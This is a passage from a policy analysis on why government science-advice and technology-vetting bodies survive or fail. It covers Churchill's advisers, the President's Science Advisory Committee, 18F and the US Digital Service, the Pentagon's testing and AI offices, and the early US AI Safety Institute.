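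The Air Staff had made the morale of German civilians the main target on 14 February, six weeks before Lindemann's minute, so he did not invent the policy. Langworth concludes that the minute strengthened the case but changed nothing already agreed, which probably understates its effect. Churchill had approved the resumption of bombing, but the Defence Committee never ruled on the Air Staff's plan, and the minute helped the bomber force keep its resources when it might have lost them.

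Lindemann's figures went to Churchill before any scientist who doubted them had seen them. Tizard sent his critique to Lindemann and Sinclair, both of whom already favoured the policy. Churchill did hear reservations from Sinclair, who listed four conditions that the forecast depended on, and the cabinet asked a High Court judge to review the competing claims. The judge doubted that Germany could withstand 12 to 18 months of intensified bombing if Russia held out. No scientist with Lindemann's access to the prime minister argued the other side. In his reply to critics, summarised in The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*, Snow wrote that "we must never tolerate a scientific overlord again", however wise the person. This argument, the strongest part of his case, does not depend on his portrait of Lindemann.

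### The President's Science Advisory Committee

In November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower brought a panel of outside scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Its chairman, first James Killian and then George Kistiakowsky, was also his personal science adviser. The committee later had several hundred scientists on its panels and, from 1962, a full-time office with about a dozen scientists. Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *Advice and Dissent*, wrote that the committee was there to counterbalance the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" that agencies sent to the president.

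Eisenhower's scientists advised him well for several years. Stever, who later advised Nixon and Ford, credits them with early proposals for NASA, better warning of missile attack, and killing "some truly bad ideas" in military technology. He says they had influence because most of them knew each other from wartime laboratories and hardly anyone else in the White House worked on national security. Under President Kennedy, the National Security Council's staff took over much of that work. The science adviser's agenda spread to food, the environment and energy, where analysis seldom gave a clear answer. President Johnson began to lose confidence in the arrangement as the Vietnam War went on.

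Then PSAC members started disagreeing with the White House in public. In March 1968 the physicist Richard Garwin and his colleague Hans Bethe published an article criticising missile defence, which drew on their work for PSAC's panels. A year later Garwin wrote a report for Nixon on a proposed supersonic airliner and then testified to Congress, according to his list in *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*. When Nixon asked Congress to fund a missile defence system called Safeguard in 1969, he made it known that he relied on the Pentagon for technical judgement. Former PSAC members and science advisers then testified against the system one after another. They said they were speaking as private citizens, but supporters of the projects saw it differently. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book, opens with one supporter accusing prominent scientists of using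 scare tactics.

In autumn 1972 PSAC met to discuss how to improve its relations with the president and learned that it was finished. "We've been fired," the physicist Luis Alvarez told Stever as he left the room. In January 1973 Nixon announced a reorganisation that also abolished the full-time office. Congress had 60 days to object and did not. One congressman told Stever, "I guess the president can organize his White House any way he wants." The committee ended without a change of president. Nixon, who had just won a second term, had stopped trusting it, and having a permanent staff inside the White House did not protect it.

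### How the arrangement fails

Trust narrows the range of advice a leader hears. Once Churchill had a clear one-page answer from his friend Lindemann, he had little reason to seek a second opinion, so Lindemann did not need to silence Tizard. Calling a critic a defeatist makes it harder for the next one to speak up.

Privacy makes errors harder to find. Tizard could expose the weak points in Lindemann's estimate within three weeks because Lindemann had written down his assumptions. He could not have done so if Lindemann had given his advice by phone. Even a written report may not help if others control how the public hears about it. During the Safeguard debate, the Pentagon's research chief, John Foster, cited an expert committee's report in support of the system. According to *Invoking the Experts*, another chapter of the same book, Sidney Drell, a physicist on the committee, objected that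 Foster was crediting the group with recommendations it had not made. The public learned of the discrepancy only because Drell was willing to contradict an official.

A trusted individual's influence can also end abruptly. When George W. Bush became president in 2001, his administration dismissed the State Department's entire arms control advisory board, which Garwin chaired, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed* (2001). An official title does not prevent this. Zuckerman lost much of his say over defence while he was still chief scientific adviser to the whole British government. He had taken that post in 1964 while keeping the same role at the Ministry of Defence, but he and the new defence secretary, Denis Healey, did not get on, and after the 1965 defence review he worked only from the Cabinet Office, according to Archives Hub's *Zuckerman Archive*.

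### A trusted adviser with a permanent staff

A leader could have both an adviser they listen to and a permanent team that does the testing. Jade Leung's double role at the UK institute and in Downing Street was an attempt to combine the two. The historical cases suggest that this can work, but only under certain conditions.

An adviser's staff must be able to put findings in writing under their own names and send them to people other than the adviser. Lindemann had a capable staff, but their work usually reached Churchill as Lindemann's personal advice. Bensusan-Butt's study of the photographs, however, circulated in August 1941, so the air force could challenge its statistics, and the finding held up. Someone who disagrees also needs a way to reach the leader before the decision, which Tizard lacked in 1942.

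The team's existence should not depend on the adviser or, ideally, on the leader. Congress established the White House science office by law in 1976, three years after Nixon abolished its predecessor. But the outside advisory council that David Sacks joined in 2026 still depends on each president to renew its charter.

The hardest condition concerns what stays private. Leaders will speak frankly only to advisers who keep their confidence, while the public can trust a testing team only if it publishes results that the leader dislikes. PSAC's members tried to advise privately and criticise publicly, and Nixon came to regard them as opponents. One solution is to separate the roles: the adviser keeps conversations confidential, and the testing team publishes its measurements on a fixed schedule. The adviser would then have to defend a team whose findings might embarrass the government, and the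 leader would have to keep listening to both.

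## Why did 18F and the US Digital Service not survive 2025?

A full-time staff did not protect 18F or the US Digital Service (USDS) in 2025, just as it had not protected the White House science office from Nixon in 1973. Together the two units had about 300 staff, written methods and more than ten years of work behind them. Both had survived President Trump's first inauguration in 2017, but less than six weeks after his second, he had handed USDS to Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and his officials had closed 18F.

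### Two answers to a failed website

HealthCare.gov, the federal site for buying health insurance, opened in October 2013 and broke down with only about 2,000 people using it at once, according to Schwoerer's *How 18F Transformed Government Technology and Why Its Elimination Matters*. After engineers repaired it, the White House created the U.S. Digital Service (USDS) in August 2014 to keep other projects from failing the same way. HealthCare.gov was still first on the list of priority projects in the USDS's *2016 Report to Congress*.

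18F is less directly linked to the failure. White House officials and the General Services Administration (GSA) began planning a team of outside technologists in January 2013, nine months before the site opened, according to the GSA inspector general's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016). Some of the first recruits were already in government on short fellowships and did not want to leave. The failed launch gave the plan political backing, and GSA announced 18F in March 2014.

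USDS was part of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. It focused on troubled projects and sometimes sent engineers to agencies that had not asked for them. 18F worked only with agencies that invited it and charged them by the hour. In *Learning From the Legacy of 18F*, Eaves and Hartley (2025) compared USDS to the Marine Corps and 18F to the Peace Corps. Hartley co-founded 18F.

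Congress paid for USDS through a fund for overseeing federal IT. 18F drew on GSA's Acquisition Services Fund, which Congress created in 2006 and GSA refills with fees from other agencies. The fund held $1.29 billion in February 2016. 18F used the money like a long-term loan and had to repay it by charging agencies $146 to $205 an hour, depending on the employee's grade. GSA's leaders chose this source partly because it could keep funding 18F from one administration to the next.

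Neither unit had a statutory basis. GSA's administrator and the White House created 18F and USDS respectively, each by their own decision. Amy Gleason, who ran USDS after Trump renamed it, told a court in 2025 that it "has no independent statutory basis", according to *DOGE* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

Most of the staff were temporary as well. GSA hired technologists for two years, with one possible extension of two more, under Schedule A, an authority that lets agencies skip the usual open competition. These short terms kept bringing in people with recent industry experience. 18F grew from 33 people in April 2014 to 201 in March 2016, and 93% of them held time-limited posts. USDS, which had 230 people in August 2024, also relied on short appointments.

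### What the two units examined

18F and USDS vetted software projects, vendors, contracts and technical job applicants, but seldom AI models. By the summer of 2016, 18F had helped 18 agencies with 32 projects and USDS had helped 11 agencies with 13, according to GAO's *Digital Service Programs* (2016). 18F's staff built websites, drafted tender documents (including one for a child welfare data system) and taught officials how to choose and supervise contractors. They also built a tool called CALC that lets buyers compare contract prices across the government.

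Good advice on a contract can be worth far more than it costs. In Moynihan's *Requiem for 18F*, Waldo Jaquith, who worked at 18F from 2016 to 2020, says that he and three colleagues saved the Defense Department $500 million in a three-day project. At 18F's top rate in 2016, four people working three eight-hour days would have cost just under $20,000. Jaquith does not name the project, so outsiders cannot check his figure, but even a thousandth of that saving would have covered the bill.

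The same skill matters when an agency buys AI. The Social Security Administration hired 18F to help it buy a new system for processing disability cases in small steps, with working software at each stage. Suppose the agency now wanted an AI model to summarise claimants' medical files. A vendor would probably offer benchmark scores and a demonstration. A buyer who worked the way 18F did would first pay for a short trial, run the model on old files that the agency's own examiners had summarised, and count the diagnoses it missed. The contract would let the agency repeat the test whenever the vendor updated the model, and leave without losing its data. The agency would need someone on the government's side who can interpret the results and has nothing to sell, but it would not need the specialists who test whether a model can build a cyberweapon.

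### Losses, shortcuts and overlap

18F lost $31.66 million between its launch and June 2016. Its managers forecast revenue of $32.6 million for the 2015 fiscal year and collected $22.3 million. For 2016 they forecast $84.2 million and had collected $27.8 million with one quarter left. Staff spent 52% of their time on work that no client paid for, including training, leave, publicity and a new logo. The financial plan assumed that 50–53% of their time would be billable, so the actual 48% was only slightly short. By a rough calculation, reaching 53% would have raised revenue for those nine months to about $31 million, against costs of $41 million. The rates were therefore also too low, and GSA had set them low to avoid discouraging clients.

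Charging fees caused other problems. Agreements took 35 to 65 days to complete, but clients often wanted help at once, so staff began billable work before the paperwork was final on 50 of the 202 agreements the inspector general reviewed. GSA's lawyers warned 18F against this at least 22 times. Eaves and Hartley add that the constant need to sell sometimes kept 18F from working on the most important problems. A vetting team funded by fees also has a reason to please the official who hired it, who may not want to hear that the project is failing.

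The security findings were more embarrassing because 18F judged other people's software. A month after Trump's first inauguration, GSA OIG (2017) reported that GSA had not approved 86% of the software 18F used. None of 18F's 18 information systems had proper authorisation throughout the period examined, and at least two held personal information. 18F had also signed $24.8 million of technology contracts and agreements without the required review by GSA's chief information officer. The inspector general blamed managers at 18F and GSA's central IT office.

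Members of Congress also wondered why the government needed two such teams. Nextgov's *House Oversight Probes Obama's Tech Teams* (2016) reported on a hearing where members pressed the heads of both. GAO's *Information Technology* (2021) found that USDS and 18F did not always coordinate their guidance to agencies, which risked giving officials conflicting advice.

The units had a reasonable defence. GSA's leaders said many programmes paid for from the same fund lost money in their early years, and 18F's managers expected to break even in 2020. Clients were mostly happy. 18F (2016) noted that 23 of the 26 agencies that answered a GAO survey were pleased with its work, and USDS scored an average of 4.67 out of 5, according to Nextgov's *Digital Service Teams Sidestep CIOs, Lack Clear Performance Metrics* (2016). These ratings somewhat overstate agencies' satisfaction with 18F, because agencies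 that distrusted it never hired it. Eaves and Hartley argue that the overlap between the units was useful, since USDS dealt with emergencies while 18F joined projects early enough to prevent them. Their argument is persuasive for project work, but it doesn't justify contradictory guidance.

### Why they survived 2017

The first Trump administration abolished neither 18F nor USDS, though it could easily have closed 18F in 2017. The inspector general had just published damaging reports, and the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints, had ordered GSA to investigate how it paid for 18F's parent service. GSA concluded that using the fund was proper but that the service's leaders had committed "gross mismanagement". Congress told GAO to keep reviewing both units. Gleason worked at USDS during that term.

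Several things probably helped 18F and the US Digital Service survive the change of president in 2017. 18F had no budget line of its own that a president or a committee could eliminate. Its managers had accepted the inspector general's recommendations and, as Government Technology reported, were adding controls on time-keeping and agreements. The two units mostly repaired services that both parties wanted to work, such as disability claims for veterans. Trump also did not arrive in 2017 with his own technology team that wanted to replace them.

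### January to March 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order that renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, keeping its initials. The order moved the service out of the budget office to become a separate part of the Executive Office of the President. It also created a temporary organisation inside the service to carry out DOGE's programme until 4 July 2026. A former employee told Goldman (2025), in *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency*, that she had thought the order must be a joke.

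Musk's team gained an existing White House office without having to ask Congress for one. In February many of the original staff lost their jobs or resigned in protest, though some stayed and continued their projects. Two people with knowledge of the office told Fortune (2025) that Gleason had pushed career staff to take on at least two candidates who had failed its screening, and that DOGE later hired both. If their account is right, the service's screening still rejected candidates but no longer kept them from being hired.

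Also in February, Trump told agencies to prepare large-scale staff cuts, starting with offices whose work no law required, which made 18F an obvious candidate. Around midnight on 28 February the administration eliminated 18F and laid off its staff of about 100.

### What was left by late 2026

18F failed the first three of the five points of durability. It has no legal existence, no staff and no access to the projects it used to examine. Its guides disappeared from federal websites, though former employees had saved copies and put them back online. Its influence lasted longer because GSA had already taken over some of its products. The US Web Design System, a kit for building accessible government sites, got a new head from the Treasury in September 2026, according to *GSA's web design system head replaced with Treasury AI engineer* (Robles, 2026).

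It is less clear whether the renamed USDS survived. When the temporary organisation within it reached its end date, DOGE announced that its formal mission had "come to an end", according to Fox Business' *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (2026). But Trump's order set no end date for the service itself, and GAO noted in August that the service's work could continue. The White House had requested $35 million for the service in the April budget. Some of DOGE's people also remained in posts across the government, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026).

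The service shrank and then partly recovered. It employed the equivalent of 49 full-time staff in the 2025 fiscal year. By April 2026 it had about 90 employees and was still hiring, one of its directors said in FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (2026). GAO identified 206 people who worked on DOGE's programme from White House posts between January 2025 and January 2026, at least 128 of whom had left those posts by the end of that period.

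The US DOGE Service has kept its access to agencies because its staff still work inside them. *DOGE is about making government services easier to access, its head says* (Government Executive, 2026) reports that Gleason said in spring 2026 that its priorities were better services, modern systems, fighting fraud and hiring technologists. She has also complained that the government buys software as if it were buying "ships and paper", according to GovCIO Media & Research, and 18F's staff might have made the same complaint. *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026) reports that in June she said the service was "largely continuing that same mission" as its predecessor, but that by then she had taken another job, running a health technology office at the Medicare agency.

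The service's openness suffered most. Officials say it now keeps its records under the Presidential Records Act, which leaves their management to the president. The White House did not respond to GAO's requests for interviews, and the budget director said he had no plans for a closing report on DOGE. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how much influence the service has or whether its advice is good.

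### The Tech Force and other successors

The administration pushed 20,000 technology workers out of government in 2025 and then began recruiting new ones. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, launched the US Tech Force, which aims to bring in about 1,000 technologists a year for terms of one or two years. It hires under Schedule A, as 18F did, and USDS helps interview candidates.

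Tech Force hiring has been slower than planned. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that ten recruits had started work by May 2026, about 60 by June and about 500 by November, which was half the goal for the first group. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval programme for cloud software, wrote in an August post that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult. GSA temporarily put him on leave because of the post.

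The Tech Force differs from 18F in two ways that matter for vetting. It is a hiring scheme whose recruits are paid by individual agencies and answer to the agency heads, so a member who finds that a favoured AI product does not work has no separate team to support them. The Tech Force also depends on industry. Its roughly 30 partners at launch included OpenAI, xAI, Google's public-sector arm and Palantir, all of which sell to the government. The partners offer training, nominate their own employees to serve, and agree to consider members for jobs afterwards. The engineering managers are expected to come mostly from these firms.

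Those managers must take unpaid leave or resign, but OPM expects they can usually keep deferred pay such as unvested shares, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. Conflict-of-interest law bars them from work that affects their own finances, so ethics officials have to check assignments case by case. LawAI also found that the programme focuses more on getting agencies to use AI than on evaluating it, and suggested adding evaluation to its projects.

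Two smaller programmes fill part of the gap. The US Digital Corps, a fellowship for people early in their careers, graduated its largest class so far in July 2026 (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The National Design Studio, a temporary organisation that several DOGE veterans joined, redesigns government websites and reports to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Jaquith, who now works at a small nonprofit advising governments on buying software, says he used to send agencies that needed more help to 18F but has "nowhere to send them now".

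### Weighing the explanations

The most common explanation is that neither unit was established by statute, which accounts for how quickly they ended. Trump could take over USDS with one signature, and no one had to repeal a law to close 18F. But neither unit had a statute in 2017 either, so this cannot explain why they survived that change of government and not the one in 2025. A law might not have been enough to save them, since DOGE also dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which Congress had written into law.

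The same objection applies to fee income and short terms, which were also in place in 2017. Critics could point to 18F's early losses, but there is little sign that money drove the closure. Closing a unit that charges for its work saves little if its clients then have to pay consultants instead. The fund that GSA's leaders chose for 18F may have helped it through the change of government in 2017, but GSA's administrator controls that fund, so it offered no protection from GSA itself. Short terms made both units easy to empty. If GSA had only stopped hiring for 18F, almost all of its staff would have been gone within four years.

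Dependence on one sponsor explains more, especially for USDS. Its authority came from the White House, so control of it passed to the next president. 18F had some distance from the president but similarly relied on GSA's leaders. Eaves and Hartley, who saw 18F from the inside, say it did well under supportive leaders and became vulnerable when that support faded. They also say contractors lobbied against it, but they cite nothing that connects this to the 2025 decision.

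The biggest change since 2017 was the arrival of a rival team, DOGE. It wanted what USDS already had, which was engineers with the president's backing and access to every agency's systems. It had less need of 18F, whose existence was awkward for it. Jaquith thinks DOGE destroyed 18F because 18F's record undermined the claim that government cannot work well. Moynihan, a scholar of public administration, points to conservative media that had attacked 18F's staff as radicals, and to a post by Musk shortly afterwards. Both men sympathise with 18F, and no official record of the reasons has been released to check their accounts against. The order of events fits a takeover better than an audit, since DOGE seized USDS, which it could use, in January and its allies closed 18F in March, without publishing any assessment of either office's work.

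## What happened to AI testing at the Pentagon?

18F and the US Digital Service had no statute, so what happened to them shows little about how well a statute protects an office. The Pentagon allows a closer comparison, because two of its offices examine AI and Congress wrote detailed protections for only one. The testing office (the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation) independently checks whether new weapons, including any AI in them, work in combat conditions. The AI office (the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office) promotes AI across the armed forces and tests some of it. Both offices lost much of their staff in 2025.

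### An office that promotes AI and tests it

The AI office grew out of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up by memo in June 2018. The centre's legal basis was section 238 of that summer's defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the centre's job was to turn AI research into working tools and to coordinate projects costing more than $15 million a year. Its early projects included predicting when equipment would need repair and helping with disaster relief.

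The centre reported to the department's chief information officer. In December 2021 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, ordered a new office to succeed it, again under section 238, reporting directly to her. The AI office was fully running in 2022, after absorbing the centre and three other teams: the Defense Digital Service (the Pentagon's counterpart to USDS), the chief data officer's staff, and the team behind a data platform called Advana. The duties the research service quotes from a February 2022 memo were strategy, policy, digital infrastructure and removing barriers to the use of AI, and did not include testing.

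The AI Assessment and Assurance division did the testing. David Jin, who led it, developed tools for testing AI systems and monitoring them in use, along with the department's approach to evaluating large language models, according to CDAO's *Leadership* page. Testers who work in the same organization as the people who build and buy the tools can find faults early, when they are easier to fix. But a bad result delays a project that the testers' own boss wants to finish.

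### Departures, cuts and a move

The AI office has had at least four permanent heads since 2022. Craig Martell left in early 2024 and Radha Plumb in January 2025, when the administration changed. Douglas Matty took over that spring, and Cameron Stanley, who came from Amazon's cloud business, runs it now.

Matty took over an office that was already losing people. DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* listed among the departures the deputy for mission analytics, the acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance, and the director of the Defense Digital Service with her whole team. One official described the organisation as "clearly in crisis". Another defence official replied that many of the changes matched staff better to the office's functions. The office would not say how many people had accepted the government's offers to resign.

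The office then abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in the 2024 fiscal year. An official told DefenseScoop that this had "minimal mission impact" because every other directorate had its own technical staff (*Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'*). The official would not say where the abolished directorate's people and money had gone.

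Staff losses set back Advana, the Pentagon's AI-data platform. It began in 2021 as an accounting tool and by 2023 had more than 72,000 users, more than its design could handle. The office paused development in 2024 to rebuild it and planned a ten-year contract worth up to $15 billion. Then two of the top architects left along with supporting staff, a loss of nearly 60%, and the office put the contract on hold, according to Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform*. One official said contractor staff had also fallen by 80%, though a person familiar with the contracts attributed that to normal transitions. The Pentagon called claims of dysfunction "unfounded".

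The work that stalled at Advana was partly vetting, although Advana is not a testing programme. Specialists have to verify that new software or data is secure and reliable before the department connects it to a platform. Clearing one data source for training an AI system can take months. "Literally, there's no one else to do it," an official told Defense One.

On 14 August 2025 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, issued a memo making the AI office report to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, instead of to Feinberg himself. The office said the change would speed up the use of AI across the department (CDAO, 2025). Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint AI Center, thought it signalled to the forces that AI "isn't a priority". The Congressional Research Service called the move an effective demotion and cited the precedent of the Defense Innovation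 Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. That unit had also once reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, and officials thought the arrangement weakened it. Congress later required the unit's director to report directly to the defence secretary.

In November 2026 the office became the Super Intelligence Office, under the same Trump order that gave the US institute its latest name. Its stated job is to give the forces AI tools "at speed and scale", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

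What became of the assessment division is unclear. In September 2026 the office's website named nine leaders, none with testing as their stated job. Jin had moved on to lead the rollout of GenAI.mil, the department's platform for generative AI, and then became acting deputy for business-side AI. The chief of staff had previously held the same post at the US DOGE Service. The redesigned site names only Stanley and his deputy. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for battlefield awareness and command. An anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were empty.

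### A tester with its own law

Congress created the testing office after the M16 rifle jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed its tests. The Senate voted for it 91 to 5, according to a letter from members of the armed services committees published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The armed services run most of the tests themselves, and the office reviews their plans, watches the tests and reports on the results.

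Its law, in the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section, protects it in several ways:

- The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, on fitness and without regard to party. The president may dismiss the director but must give Congress the reasons.
- The director can take findings straight to the defence secretary without anyone's approval, and is independent of the officials who buy weapons.
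- The director may see any record or data needed for the job and may send observers to tests.
- The office reports to Congress every January, with an unclassified version if the main report is secret.
- The director "shall have sufficient professional staff".

The AI office has no comparable set of protections. Only the last item on the list is vague, because the law gives no number.

### The order of May 2025

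On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with no more than one senior executive. He ended all contractor support within seven days and put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, in charge. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year, according to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The office cost about $377 million a year, CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. The Pentagon later acknowledged that DOGE had taken part in the internal review behind the order.

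Press counts of the original staff varied, from 94 people in all in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) to 118 civilians in the CBS report. GAO, working from the office's own data, counted 126 authorised civilian posts. Only 106 of them were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks most of the posts down by unit:

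| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total shown | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May column falls 37 short of 126, presumably because the table leaves out units that closed. The office abolished two directorates, including the one that handled policy and emerging technologies, which would have been a natural place to handle questions about AI.

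The office had 265 weapons programmes under oversight in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. Even with the shorter list, the load rose from about two programmes per authorised civilian post to nearly four, counting the posts restored by January 2026. Officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more of them, often in fields they did not know, such as electronic warfare. They feared that weapons would reach the troops with unrecorded faults. GAO shared the concern but did not identify a case where this had happened. The office was created partly because of a faulty rifle, and the watchdog group POGO noted in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that operational testing of the Army's new rifle had dropped off the oversight list.

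### The case for the cuts

Hegseth described the functions he was cutting as "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory" and said the change would help "warfighters get what they need faster", DefenseScoop reported. In November 2025 he put the argument more fully: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops who wait for a new weapon go on fighting with the old one, so slow testing can also lead to deaths. The argument is serious, and it applies with some force to AI, where a model may be out of date before a long trial ends.

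Some evidence also makes the cuts look less drastic. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. The office dropped some programmes because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. The cyber unit, which is closest to software, had nine of its ten posts back by January 2026.

The defence is weaker as a justification for cutting the office so deeply and so quickly. GAO had criticised the department's testing policies in December 2025, but partly because they did not involve testers early enough, and fixing that takes more of the testers' time. Congress asked for a report on the reorganisation's effects, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadline, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Robert Behler, who ran the office in Trump's first term, did not think 30 people could do the work,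 "especially the annual report", which ran to 498 pages for 2024. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the cuts would amount to reversing congressional policy.

Hegseth's order relied heavily on the word "non-statutory". He treated the duties listed in law as the most the office should do, and 30 civilians as enough to do them. The consequences are clearest for the "middle tier" of weapons programmes, a fast track that skips many of the usual steps. The law does not name these programmes, and in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more. Its staff worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid testing. An AI tool that the services buy as a quick prototype could avoid testing in the same way.

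### What Congress has ordered since

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act of December 2025. The defence secretary must now request enough money for the testing office to do its legal duties. According to a note in the U.S. Code, until 30 September 2027 he may not cut seven named testing programmes, including the cyber assessment programme, unless he first sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days. Six months after the act passed, GAO still found that the staff cuts limited how widely and deeply the office could oversee testing.

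The same act makes the assessment of AI models a legal duty for the first time on this scale. Under section 1533, *Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight* (U.S. Congress, 2025), the defence secretary must meet four deadlines:

1. By 1 June 2026, set up a team from across the department, led by the head of the AI office.
2. By 1 January 2027, choose which organisations will lead on AI in each field.
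3. By 1 June 2027, finish a standard framework for assessing models, with performance standards, test procedures and security requirements.
4. By 1 January 2028, assess every major AI system with it.

A system counts as major only if a failure of its security would do serious harm, at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it supports military operations or the department's other work. A targeting tool with 300 users would therefore fall outside the duty, however dangerous its mistakes were. The act also does not require the department to withdraw a system that performs badly. It puts the office that promotes AI in charge of the framework, which is meant partly to enable "rapid development or procurement". The team ends in 2030, when another part of the department is to take over its duties.

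Other sections address narrower risks. One bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, with exceptions for research and testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Another, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required a security policy for AI systems within 180 days and a report by 31 August 2026.

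There is little public sign of progress on section 1533. In September 2026, three months after the first deadline, the AI office's leadership page did not mention the new team. This is weak evidence, because the page listed people, not committees, and the act requires the department to brief only the congressional defence committees. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence act lists both a programme for reporting AI incidents and a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models, which suggests the committee wants speed as well as checks.

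### The two offices on the five points

The law protects the testing office's existence much more strongly than the AI office's. Hegseth could cut three-quarters of the testing office's civilian posts by memo, but he had to keep a director, a core staff and every duty the law assigns it. Only Congress can abolish it. Feinberg also used a memo to move the AI office down a level, and Section 238 did not stop him. Still, the AI office has survived a change of government and several new heads, and the 2025 act gives its chief a new legal duty.

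Hegseth cut the testing office even though its statute required "sufficient" staff. By January 2026 it had recovered to 45 of its 126 posts. The AI office has published no comparable figures, so evidence of the scale of its losses comes largely from anonymous officials and from the budget line that disappeared.

The testing office has a legal right to weapons, software and test data. But its staff could not reach the central store of test data for about two months after Hegseth ended the contract of the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit that kept it. Staff also lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified work. The AI office runs many of the department's AI tools and can easily examine them, but only as their owner. The department can also draw on the National Security Agency's tests of commercial models.

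Both offices have become less open. By 31 July 2026, all the testing office's unclassified annual reports were gone from its website. The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth argued that those who wrote the law had always meant the public to see them. The law itself requires an unclassified version for Congress but does not mention a website. The AI office has never had that reporting duty, and removing its leaders' names from its site broke no such rule.

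The testing office has also lost influence with the armed services. Its senior executive deputies ranked roughly with two-star generals, and GAO found that they had kept the office running through changes of administration and director. Hegseth's order removed those posts and left the deputies' work to less senior staff, who do it alongside their existing jobs and now have to tell a general's programme office when its weapon does not work. The AI office's influence is harder to judge, because its announcements describe how quickly it delivers tools but don't show whether a bad test result would hold one back.

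## What survived of the US AI Safety Institute?

The US institute has weaker legal protection than either Pentagon office because Congress has never passed a law to establish it. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions, inside the measurement agency NIST, and any commerce secretary could close it. Yet it survived the change of government that ended 18F. By May 2026, five leading American developers had agreed to let it test their models, up from two under Biden. Most of the damage to the institute came later in 2026, also under President Trump.

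### Founding and first agreements

Officials announced the institute at Britain's AI Safety Summit, and Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. It started with $10 million and a consortium of outside organisations that had more than 280 members by the end of 2024.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the institute examine their major new models before and after release. Late that year the US and UK institutes published joint evaluations of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. American officials later stopped telling the public what they found in named American products.

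Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, which removed the presidential instructions behind much of the institute's work. Kelly left the following month. The institute remained because the Commerce Department had created it and the department's new leaders had not yet decided what to do with it.

### A new name in June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided to keep the US AI Safety Institute but rename it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department called the center "pro-innovation, pro-science" in the headline of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

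The renaming changed what the institute tested for more than how it tested. Lutnick told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, to study foreign models, and to be the industry's main point of contact in government. He also asked it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, an unusual task for a testing body.

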